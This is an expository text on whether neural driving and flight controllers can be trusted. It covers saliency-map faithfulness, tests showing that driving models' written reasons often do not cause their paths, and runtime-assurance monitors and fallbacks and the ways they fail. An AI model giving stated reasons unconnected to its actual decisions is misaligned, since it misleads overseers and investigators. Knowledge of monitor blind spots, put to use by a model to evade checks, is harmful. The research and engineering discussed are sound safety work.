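Knowing why a network braked for a child may help an engineer judge whether it will brake for her elsewhere, even without proof that it will detect every child. A network that responded to the child herself will probably brake for her on another street too, but one that responded to the school sign beside her may not. Jacovi and Miller's intrinsic trust, which comes from following how a system reaches its decisions, depends on explanations like these.

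An explanation has to be faithful, meaning it describes what actually produced the decision. It can be plausible without being faithful, as the shoppers' explanations of their choice of stockings were.

### Readable models, saliency maps and internal features

Engineers can build a model simple enough to read, explain a finished network's decisions after the fact, or analyse the features inside the network.

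| Approach | What it takes in | What it gives out | How to test faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model, such as a short list of rules | Measured quantities, such as distance and speed | A decision and the rule behind it | Work through the rule by hand, since the explanation is the calculation |
| After-the-fact explanation, such as a saliency map | One input and the network's response to it | A score for each part of the input | Alter the input, or scramble the weights, and check whether the result fits the explanation |
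| Analysis of internal features | The outputs of the network's units for many inputs | A meaning for a unit or pattern, such as "pedestrian ahead" | Force the pattern up or down and check whether the car's path changes accordingly |

A readable model might brake whenever an obstacle is closer than *v*²/8 metres, the stopping distance of a car travelling at *v* metres per second and decelerating at 4 metres per second squared. Anyone can check why it braked by comparing *v*²/8 with the distance to the obstacle.

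The most familiar after-the-fact explanation for image networks is a saliency map, which colours each pixel by how much it mattered to the network's decision. The simplest kind uses calculus to find how much a slight change in each pixel would change the network's score.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test called infidelity, which treats such a map as a prediction. If *s*(*x*) is the network's score for a picture *x*, *I* is a change to the picture, and *φ* is the list of pixel scores in the map, then:

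infidelity = average of (*φ*·*I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²

Suppose the braking score is 0.9 and the map assigns 0.6 of it to the child's pixels. Blanking out those pixels should lower the score to 0.3. If the score falls only to 0.8, the map's error is 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the average when squared.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that a faithful explanation shows how a network currently decides, which may not involve the evidence the network should use. In the paper's experiments, training networks to produce more plausible explanations did not reliably make the explanations more faithful.

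A map can also be right about one picture without showing how the network will treat the next. The small braking network that overlooked mid-grey coats braked for coats with a brightness of 0.3 or 0.7. At both values, a slight change in brightness leaves the network's score unchanged, so a map would correctly give brightness no importance. At 0.5, the car drives on because of the coat's brightness.

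To analyse a network's internal features, engineers might record a layer's outputs for thousands of pictures and train a simple second model to predict from those outputs whether a pedestrian is present. If the predictions are accurate, the layer contains that information, but the rest of the network may not use it. To check whether it does, engineers have to change the outputs and see whether the vehicle's path changes. Even then, they have explained only one feature and have no complete list of the others.

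### The sanity checks of 2018

Researchers used to judge saliency maps largely by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on the network. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time or cumulatively from the last layer back to the first. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explained what the original had learned should change. In a second test, they compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels.

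Maps made from plain gradients changed in the tests, but *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that some other methods did not depend on the network's weights or its training data. These included guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which produce crisp, convincing outlines. An edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines, can produce similar pictures without any network, so a map like this would outline a child neatly even if the network had ignored her. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats the warning that such maps may look coherent but have nothing to do with the model's decision.

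*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the result depends on the task. It used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the modified check, so a method that fails the original check may still be useful for some tasks. But nobody has a correct map to compare with, so even a pass doesn't prove that a map is right.

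### How driving models produce reasons in words

Several companies have built driving models that produce written explanations, which are easier to understand than coloured pictures. Wayve's LINGO-1 (2023) produced commentary on driving but did not control the car. LINGO-2 (2024) produced both the commentary and the path. Waymo's EMMA, a research model from 2024, generates a rationale before it outputs a path. The rationale covers the scene, the critical objects, what those objects are doing, and a driving decision.

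*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes NVIDIA's driving model in detail. A vision-language model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, then writes a short reason for the driving decision, one word or word fragment at a time. A second network, the "action expert", then produces the path by starting with random values for acceleration and curvature over the next six seconds and refining them in a few steps. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write the reason.

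*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert refines the path using the numbers stored for the images as well as those for the written reason. Information about a pedestrian can therefore reach the path without passing through the words.

Human annotators, or more often another AI model, wrote the reasons in the training data, not the drivers themselves. They looked at what a driver had done and gave a reason for it, using only causes that were visible before the driver acted. Alpamayo-R1 learned from these examples to write reasons that fit the driving, which does not mean that it learned to base its driving on them.

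NVIDIA tried to use reinforcement learning to connect its driving model's reasons to the path the car took. In a small version of the model, rewarding only the quality of the reasons raised their average grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the score for consistency between reason and path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for consistency raised that score to 0.85. Software checked consistency by comparing the action named in the reason with the path, so a car that stopped for a red light could pass even if the reason it gave was a pedestrian.

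The reasons seemed to improve the driving. On difficult recordings, the path error was 12% lower than for a version trained without them. But in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish "functional" reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. They compared 200 examples from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning and found that the paths often improved even where the reasons stayed much the same or got worse.

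### Tests of whether the reason drives the action

If a driving model's stated reason produces the path it plans, changing the reason should change the path. In *More Than Meets the Eye*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one vision-language model with different information, including motion data (the car's speed, recent path and route), and scored how well each version planned the car's path over the next three seconds.

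| Information used | Writes a reason | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Images and motion data | Yes | 92.6 |
| Images and motion data | No | 92.6 |
| Motion data only | No | 92.9 |
| Images only | Yes | 54.6 |

When the researchers replaced the decision in a reason with an incompatible one from another scene, the score was still 92.4. They also mirrored the car's recent path, so a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre reversed, but in every case they inspected, the reason still supported the original direction.

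Song and colleagues also measured one model's attention, the weights that determine how strongly earlier parts of a sequence influence the next output. In the final layer, 27% of the path's attention went to the motion data, 19% to the reason and less than 2% to the images. This is consistent with the other tests, although attention alone doesn't establish what caused the path. These models seem to have learned the same shortcut as Zhai and colleagues' camera-free planner. Models trained differently might rely more on their reasons.

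One such model is Alpamayo 1.5, which was rewarded in training when its actions matched its stated reasons. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared it in a simulator with ORION, another research model. ORION looked more faithful at first, because its driving usually matched the action named in its stated reason. The researchers then gave ORION a reason that had made it brake. The same words shuffled into nonsense affected its path as much as the original reason did, and the single word "depicts", repeated, had nearly twice the effect.

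Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of its reasons. On an empty road, a false reason about a car ahead slowed it enough that it travelled 20 metres less than usual in 5.9 seconds. This makes its reasons more faithful, but it also means a wrong reason can cause a crash. With a pedestrian near the kerb, the unaltered model always stopped. When the researchers kept inserting a reason to accelerate because the road was clear, it hit the pedestrian in all four trials. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false reason had no effect.

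Nguyen and colleagues warn that the simulator's images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which probably made it rely more on the words. Results from real recordings support this. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's decision moved its path at most a fifth as far as blanking its cameras did.

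Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object a model had given as its reason. The models' new reasons no longer mentioned that object, but the new path did not always match the new reason. In 155 unaltered scenes, Alpamayo 1.5's reason included a move to the left or right, but its path ended on that side in only 71 of them. This test is probably too harsh, because the researchers checked only where the path ended, and a car that moves around an obstacle often returns to its original line.

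AutoVLA, another model, ended up on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes. But deleting its reason changed its path more than rewriting the decision did. Foutter and colleagues explain that a model can produce perfectly consistent reasons while computing its action without using them.

An unfaithful reason could still serve as a warning. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested Alpamayo-R1 on disturbed images. When the model's stated reason changed, its path shifted by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same. The disturbance may have caused both changes, but a warning only requires that they occur together. However, the test detected changes by comparing each reason with the one given for the undisturbed image, which a car in fog doesn't have.

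### Rudin, London and Krishnan

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use models they can understand for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched a black box completely would be the same calculation, so nobody would need the black box. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten.

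Rudin also argues that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones. One of her examples is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicts re-arrest about as well as a proprietary scoring system. She and David Carlson write in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) that it is unclear whether anyone ever needs a black box for a high-stakes decision.

The tests of driving models support Rudin's distrust of explanations, but her remedy, using a readable model instead, is harder to apply to a car. Her three rules use facts that a clerk can look up, whereas a car has to work from pixels, and nobody has a readable model that finds pedestrians in camera images as well as a neural network does. Rudin has helped develop networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with stored examples. A person can look at the examples, but an opaque network still computes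 the resemblance.

Her argument is stronger once the car has a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Engineers could write at least some braking decisions as readable rules, so a company that uses a network for them instead should have to show that the network drives better. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy would reply that the judgement drivers need in traffic proved very hard to write down.

Rudin's examples also involve people with time to read. A defendant's lawyer can study three rules and challenge them before a judge decides, but Alpamayo-R1 can produce a new reason every tenth of a second. A passenger who reads four words a second needs 2.5 seconds to read a ten-word reason, while a car doing 12 metres per second travels 30 metres. Only engineers before the trip and investigators after it can use the explanation.

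The philosopher Alex John London defends opaque systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that where causal knowledge is incomplete, demonstrated accuracy can matter more than an explanation, because theories about why a treatment ought to work have often been wrong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding how it works, because they have evidence that the drugs help.

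Waymo's injury record is evidence of this kind, and a passenger who relies on it doesn't need an explanation for every stop. But aspirin tablets have the same active ingredient every year, while a retrained network may respond differently to any situation. Drug makers also run trials before they sell a drug, whereas no practical trial could measure a robotaxi's death rate before it enters service, let alone an airliner's. London's argument is therefore much stronger for a controller with a long record on the roads it now drives than for a new one.

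Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020), arguing that the concept is unclear and that people want interpretability for other purposes, such as justifying a result or detecting discrimination, which they can often achieve by other means. If a city suspects that robotaxis detect children less reliably than adults, engineers can measure both detection rates without knowing what any unit in the network represents. Likewise, braking tests are more useful than an on-screen explanation to a pedestrian who wants the car to stop.

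Krishnan's argument only works when something other than an explanation can serve the same purpose. There are few substitutes when the purpose is to find out why a particular car hit a particular person.

### Debugging, crash investigation and blame

Engineers who use explanations for debugging can tolerate some wrong ones, because they can test each explanation before acting on it and lose only a little time if it is misleading. Zech and colleagues' heat maps suggested that their X-ray networks were using the corners of the images, where hospitals place markers. A researcher can test this by covering the marker and seeing whether the network's answer changes. Engineers can do the same with a school sign in a driving scene.

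Crash investigators have to work with whatever the car recorded. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe on the evening of 18 March 2018, as she crossed the road away from any crosswalk. Uber's modular system logged a great deal, including a label and a predicted path for each object.

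Fortune (2019) reported that the radar on Uber's self-driving car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, and that the system first classified her as a vehicle. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the label then alternated between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along the neighbouring lane and that an unknown object would stay still. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier movements and treated her as a new object, so it never determined that she was walking into the car's path.

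Uber's system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. Uber had programmed it to then hold back emergency braking for one second in case of a false alarm. The car was travelling at about 44 mph and was about 110 metres away when its radar detected the pedestrian. It could have stopped within 48 metres by braking at 4 metres per second squared.

Investigators used these logs to identify decisions that people had made. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system also discarded an object's history when its label changed, a design choice that Uber's engineers could reverse, much as Boeing's could correct MCAS. The logs did not show why the system mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. If a neural network did the classifying, as is usual, that error was as opaque as it would be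 in any other car.

With an end-to-end controller, investigators could replay the camera images and see the same failure to brake. They could paint out the bicycle or add a crosswalk and run the network again, which might reveal what caused the failure. But they would have no labels or predicted paths to suggest which changes to try. If the controller also wrote reasons for its decisions, investigators might find "keep speed because the road is clear". That would be a useful lead, but after the tests of 2025 and 2026 they could not assume that the car kept going for that reason.

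The logs also affected the question of blame. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief said the collision would have been hard to avoid, whether a person or a computer was driving. That claim was hard to defend once the logs showed that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

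Sensor recordings from a car driven by an end-to-end neural network could show that a pedestrian was in view, but not which design decision had kept the car from braking. To decide who was at fault, a court would have to find out from the company's records, rather than from the network, who chose the training data, what tests the company ran and who approved the release.

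## Limiting a controller that is not trusted

Engineers can limit what a network can do even when they can't explain its decisions or prove much about them. In a technique called runtime assurance, the network controls the vehicle while a simple monitor checks where the vehicle is heading. If the vehicle gets too close to danger, the monitor gives control to a fallback controller that engineers have verified. The aim is to make safety depend on the monitor and the fallback instead of on the network.

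### Switching early enough to recover

Suppose a network flies a small unmanned aircraft that must stay at least 50 metres above the ground. A monitor that waited until the aircraft reached 50 metres would act too late, because the aircraft would keep sinking while the fallback took over and pulled up. If it is sinking at speed *w*, the fallback needs *t* seconds to engage, and the aircraft can then accelerate upwards at *c*, then:

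height lost = *wt* + *w*²/2*c*

With *w* = 10 m/s, *t* = 1.1 s and *c* = 5 m/s², the aircraft loses 11 + 10 = 21 metres, so the monitor has to switch at 71 metres. If the aircraft is sinking twice as fast, it loses 62 metres and the monitor has to switch at 112. If the altimeter may be wrong by five metres, the monitor has to switch five metres higher.

The main aviation standard for this technique is F3269, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It calls the 50 metres a "predefined bound" and the 71 metres a "trigger threshold". The fallback flies the aircraft while it is between these two heights, and the monitor may return control to the network once the aircraft climbs back above the threshold. If the aircraft sinks below 50 metres, the whole system has failed. Designers must account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end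 of the recovery.

### From Simplex to F3269

The idea is older than the standard. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it to a 1998 paper on the "Simplex architecture" and to computer scientist Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a later paper by Sha, explains the principle with two programs that sort a list, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been verified. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items, but not add or delete any, and then checks whether they are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The result is therefore always correct, even if the fast program is faulty.

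A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can say whether it is correct. Sha's solution is for the system to carry out a command only if the fallback could still recover afterwards. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex controller written for that aircraft and a simpler one based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The complex controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the simpler one can stabilise. Neither is a neural network, but the same reasoning would apply if the complex one were.

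F3269, which ASTM wrote for unmanned aircraft, extends this to any function that has not gone through the usual checks, such as those in DO-178C, and explicitly mentions machine learning. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain that the monitor and the fallback must meet the level of assurance that the network's job would otherwise require. If an error by the network could be catastrophic, they must meet the strictest level. The aircraft may fly only in conditions where the monitor can detect the danger and the fallback can deal with it. If the monitor works only in daylight and the fallback only in light winds, the aircraft must stay on the ground at night or in strong winds.

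This approach makes software updates easier. Retraining a network makes much of its earlier test mileage doubtful, but the monitor and fallback stay the same, so ASTM expects that designers could upgrade the network without repeating most of the certification. They would still have to check that the new network doesn't reach the limits far more often than the old one.

Engineers also use the technique to limit people. One of the standard's examples is the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, in which the pilot is the unassured function. A licensed pilot can become disoriented or lose consciousness, so the system takes over when a crash is imminent, flies the aircraft clear of the ground, and returns control to the pilot. Sha gives a similar example of a medical pump that must remain safe however often a patient presses the button for more morphine.

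### Two aircraft flown with learned controllers

NASA and the US Air Force have both flown fighter aircraft with learned controllers inside limits of this kind.

| | NASA's NF-15B | Air Force X-62A |
|---|---|---|
| What the learned controller did | Corrected the pitch, roll and yaw commands of a conventional controller | Flew the aircraft, including in mock dogfights |
| What bounded it | Limits on its weights and signals, and safety monitors in the main flight computers | More than 200 limits, any of which could disengage it |
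| Who was on board | A pilot, who was flying the aircraft | Safety pilots, who could disengage it |

NASA wanted a modified F-15 that would stay controllable after damage. Unlike the networks in robotaxis, its networks learned in flight, adjusting their weights up to 80 times a second. In 2003 flights, an early version's outputs went only to recording equipment. Later networks affected the controls, and Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, describes how they performed during a simulated failure. Software simulated the failure by changing the movement of the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings, to make the aircraft less stable.

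With the networks switched on, the aircraft was more stable and responded more as its designers intended. But the networks' weights kept changing as the pilot manoeuvred, instead of settling as they should have. As a precaution, the team tried each failure with the networks off first. By the time of the report, pilots had flown a more severe failure with the networks off than with them on.

The networks ran on a separate computer, and Bosworth notes that a limiter restricted the signals they could send to the flight controls. These flights are good evidence that limits can contain a controller that keeps learning, but little evidence about a large, opaque one, because the networks were very simple. The pitch network had only seven weights, and engineers knew what each one did.

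Learned controllers had much more freedom on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. They began flying it in late 2022 and fought mock dogfights against a piloted F-16 in 2023. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's "safety trips" date from the 1990s and that the Air Force left them unchanged. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that things "still look like they're going bad initially" after a trip. He called the controllers "completely unproven robots" but considered every test no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

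The limits mattered partly because of how the controllers had learned. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the controllers consistently beat human pilots in simulations that had no rule against overloading the airframe. The team added such rules before the live flights. DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency that ran the programme with the Air Force, reported no major problems in the first flights but some differences from the simulations.

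*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch in the dogfights. That doesn't show how often the automatic trips acted, and 21 test flights are too few to reveal much about rare failures. Even if no pilot had to intervene in any of them, the true rate of intervention could still be as high as one flight in seven or eight. In the dogfights, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from colliding, leaving a safety pilot very little time to notice and correct a mistake.

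### A following distance for cars

A car needs limits that change with the traffic around it. In 2017, three researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One of them gives the shortest safe gap behind another car:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

- *d* is the gap, which counts as zero if the formula gives a negative number.
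- *v* is the speed of the rear car, and *u* the speed of the front car.
- *ρ* is the rear car's response time, before it starts to brake.
- *a* is the rear car's greatest possible acceleration during that time.
- *b* is the deceleration the rear car is sure to achieve once it brakes.
- *B* is the hardest the front car might brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before braking, if it accelerates as hard as it can. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping. If both cars are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), with *ρ* = 1 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s², the gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

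| Change to the example | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| The rear car responds in half a second | 40.4 m |
| The front car never brakes harder than 6 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| Both cars brake half as hard, on a slippery road | 92 m |
| The front car has already stopped | 81.5 m |

Anyone can check this rule by hand. If the assumptions hold and the rear car brakes as soon as the gap becomes too short, it won't hit the car in front, whatever its network outputs. But someone has to choose the values to assume. A gap of 56.5 metres takes 2.8 seconds to cover at that speed, and drivers in busy traffic often leave less than two seconds, so other cars would keep moving into the gap and making the robotaxi brake. An engineer could shorten the gap to 48.2 metres by assuming that the front car never brakes harder than 6 m/s², but then the robotaxi might hit one that does.

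### Monitors that depend on a network

The monitor needs the gap and the other car's speed. If these come from the same camera network that controls the car, the monitor may share that network's mistakes. If the network fails to detect a child, the monitor will find nothing in the way, even though its calculation is correct. F3269 is meant to prevent this by allowing the fallback to use only data that has passed independent checks. Radar can measure the distance to a car ahead without a neural network, but distance alone isn't enough for dealing with a child at the kerb who may step out.

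A monitor can sometimes work with less information than the controller needs. It might brake for anything solid in the car's path without identifying it. The Volvo that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's self-driving system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with the emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

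Other monitors use the network's estimate of its uncertainty. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to find the four corners of a runway in a picture and give a margin of error for each. The training penalized margins that were too small for the network's accuracy.

Ordinary software then uses the runway's real size to calculate which aircraft position best fits the four corners and where they should appear from there. If the network's corners are farther from those places than its margins of error allow, the software rejects the picture. GPS receivers use a similar check to find a faulty satellite signal.

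The researchers tested the monitor on 1,261 runway pictures by pretending that the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position then fitted the corners, and the altered cases were clearly separate from the normal ones. The result is encouraging, but the error was artificial and large.

A network also produces the margins of error, and Valentin and colleagues warn that it may give small margins even when it is wrong about an unfamiliar scene. The geometric check can detect many of these mistakes, but only if the network's estimates of the runway corners are inconsistent with one another. If the network shifted all four consistently, they could fit a false position perfectly, and the software would accept it. The check also relies on knowing the runway's exact shape, and there is no comparable plan of where pedestrians on a street should be.

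Overconfidence also causes false alarms. Four corners give eight coordinates, two more than the six numbers that describe the aircraft's position and orientation. With two extra coordinates and correct margins, the total misfit exceeds a threshold *T* with probability *e*^(−*T*/2), so a threshold of 13.8 rejects one good picture in 1,000. If the true errors are 20% larger than the network estimates, the same threshold rejects about one in 120. At 30 pictures a second, treating each as independent, false alarms would come every four seconds on average instead of every 33. The researchers found their network slightly overconfident and suggested widening its margins by about 20%.

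### When the fallback is dangerous

A car's usual fallback is to stop, which is often safe on a quiet street. But in March 2026, stopping left robotaxi passengers stranded in fast traffic on Wuhan's elevated highways. In the 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco, the car stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then tried to pull over. Engineers had designed that manoeuvre to make the car safer after a collision, and it would have done so if the pedestrian had not been under the car, which dragged her along the road.

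An aircraft can't stop in the air. If a monitor rejects a vision-based landing, the fallback can climb away, but the aircraft still has to land somewhere, with enough fuel and another way to find the runway. Small unmanned aircraft have a harsher fallback that no airline could use. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone project in which the system would end the flight if the drone left its permitted area, so that it came down away from populated places.

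Even a harmless fallback makes a vehicle useless if it acts too often. ASTM advises designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent "chattering", rapid switching back and forth between the network and the fallback. In a car, false alarms can also kill people. Suppose, for illustration, that one unnecessary stop in 1,000 leads to an injury crash. A car that stopped unnecessarily every 10,000 miles would have 0.1 such crashes per million miles, and one that did so every 100 miles would have ten, more than twice the human benchmark in the cities where Waymo operates. An engineer can reduce these crashes by making the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more real dangers.

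### People as the fallback

Many designs rely on a person to take over when the automation fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this is a poor plan. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated the jobs they could and left the rest to the operators.

Bainbridge argued that people are bad at watching a system that hardly ever fails. Research on attention had already found that even motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens. Operators who rarely control the plant also lose their skill at it, and they get less practice as the automation becomes more reliable. When they have to take over, the situation is usually abnormal and requires extra skill, and they need time to work out what is going on.

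Experiments with drivers have measured part of this delay. In an analysis of 129 studies, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019) found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over after a request. A car doing 20 m/s travels 54 metres in that time. But some drivers take much longer. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over without urgency, the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. In the slowest case, a car doing 20 m/s would have travelled more than 500 metres. These times don't measure how well people drove once they had control.

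In most of these studies, drivers received a request to take over. A driver using a Level 2 system may get none, because the system may not detect its own mistake, so she has to monitor it as well as take over when it fails. The X-62A's safety pilots had much more support in that role than a commuter does, since they were trained for it, flew short missions, and had automatic trips to help them.

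### Investigations of Tesla's supervised systems

US regulators have spent years examining whether Tesla's drivers can fill this role. In April 2024, NHTSA finished an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. NHTSA found that in more than half of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data to judge, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings to inattentive drivers, and NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the recall was adequate.

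Two later NHTSA investigations concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised). *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China* (Republic World, 2026) reports that the first opened in October 2024, after four collisions in poor visibility, and covered 2.4 million vehicles. The second began in October 2025 and covers 2.9 million. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that it concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road, and that NHTSA was examining 62 complaints by December 2025. Many drivers in the crashes said the car had given them no warning.

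Tesla replies that it has repeatedly told drivers the system can't drive by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at any time. Those warnings may matter in court, but they don't enable people to pay attention for hours. NHTSA gave the company until 23 February 2026 to answer its questions about the traffic violations. By late November, the agency was not publicly known to have closed either investigation.

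Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, that NHTSA filings listed three more deadly crashes with one of the systems engaged. An engaged system did not necessarily cause the crash, and redactions in the federal records make it hard for outsiders to tell whether it did.

Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger who sees a mistake coming can't steer or brake. The car's other protections have to work without a human fallback.

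### How much still depends on the network

In Sha's sorting example, the list would be sorted correctly however bad the unverified program was. Vehicles rarely have such a guarantee, because no monitor detects every danger and no fallback works everywhere. Suppose a network on its own would crash an aircraft once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor and fallback fail to prevent one in 1,000 of those crashes. The aircraft would then crash once in ten million hours. To meet the airliner limit of one crash in a billion hours, engineers would have to make either the network or its safeguards fail 100 times less often.

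Demonstrating better safeguards is much easier than demonstrating the billion-hour limit directly. To show that the safeguards fail in at most one dangerous situation in 100,000, engineers need about 300,000 trials without a failure, which they could run in a simulator. But the simulated dangers have to resemble the ones the network will cause, and the network's opacity makes those hard to predict. The calculation also assumes that the safeguards are no more likely to fail when the network does, which is false if, for example, fog blinds them both.

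Runtime assurance therefore removes most of the need to trust a network when engineers can state the danger as a limit, measure it independently and recover in time. An aircraft's height above flat ground, for example, meets all three conditions. People have to trust the altimeter, the threshold and the fallback instead, but engineers can inspect and test each of these separately.

City streets meet these conditions much less often. A following-distance rule would not have stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses, because the cars were not about to hit anything. Engineers could add a rule for school buses, or for any other danger they anticipate, but the monitor would still need to recognise the bus and its flashing lights, probably with a neural network.

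## What evidence regulators accept

For aircraft, and for cars in Europe, a public authority decides before the vehicle enters service whether a network that recognises school buses or runways is good enough to use. American carmakers decide for themselves, and the federal regulator may check afterwards. None of them has complete evidence, so regulators often limit permission to a minor job, a small fleet or a few streets.

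### Learning assurance for aircraft

Nobody can trace requirements to a neural network's weights, so EASA proposes to examine the data and the training as well as the trained network. It calls this approach learning assurance. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), EASA defines it as planned work to show, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements and perform well on new data and under varying conditions.

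One of EASA's worked examples, prepared with the Swiss company Daedalean, is a system that guides a landing by finding the runway in camera pictures. The developer of such a system first defines its operating domain, which might be daylight approaches to paved runways with at least five kilometres' visibility, and this determines what data are needed. The data are complete if every relevant condition appears in them, and representative if the conditions appear about as often as they will in service. A collection with one picture of each condition would be complete but unrepresentative. Even a million pictures would be neither complete nor representative if they all showed Swiss airfields in July, because they would leave out conditions found in other places and seasons.

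During training, the developer records the settings and data so that others can retrace the work, and keeps the test images separate from the training data. Engineers test the trained network, convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, and then test it again because the conversion can change some of its outputs.

EASA also wants a limit on how much worse the network could do on new data than in its tests. Suppose it gets 30 of *n* = 10,000 new pictures wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, which the gRoMA method also uses, gives an upper limit on the true error rate with 95% confidence:

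30/*n* + √(ln 20 / 2*n*) = 0.3% + 1.2% = 1.5%

Durand and colleagues allowed their landing system to miss the runway on one approach in 10,000. Supporting that figure would take about 30,000 independent test approaches, even if the network never failed. Hundreds of pictures from one approach are nearly identical, so they count for little more than one trial.

EASA distinguishes two kinds of explanation. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need detail about how the network produced its output, while a pilot needs information she can act on in time, such as a warning that the system can no longer detect the runway. The aircraft also has to record data for investigations and so the operator can notice if the system's performance declines in service.

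The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their processing, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. That condition would exclude most large networks if applied strictly. EASA asks developers to open the black box "as much as practicable" and deal with the remaining risk in other ways, which could include runtime monitors.

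### Which jobs EASA would consider

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. Its levels differ from the SAE levels for cars.

| EASA level | Who decides and acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | The system informs or advises, and a person decides and acts |
| 2 | The system can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time |
| 3A | The system decides and acts, with a person monitoring remotely |
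| 3B | The system decides and acts with no person involved |

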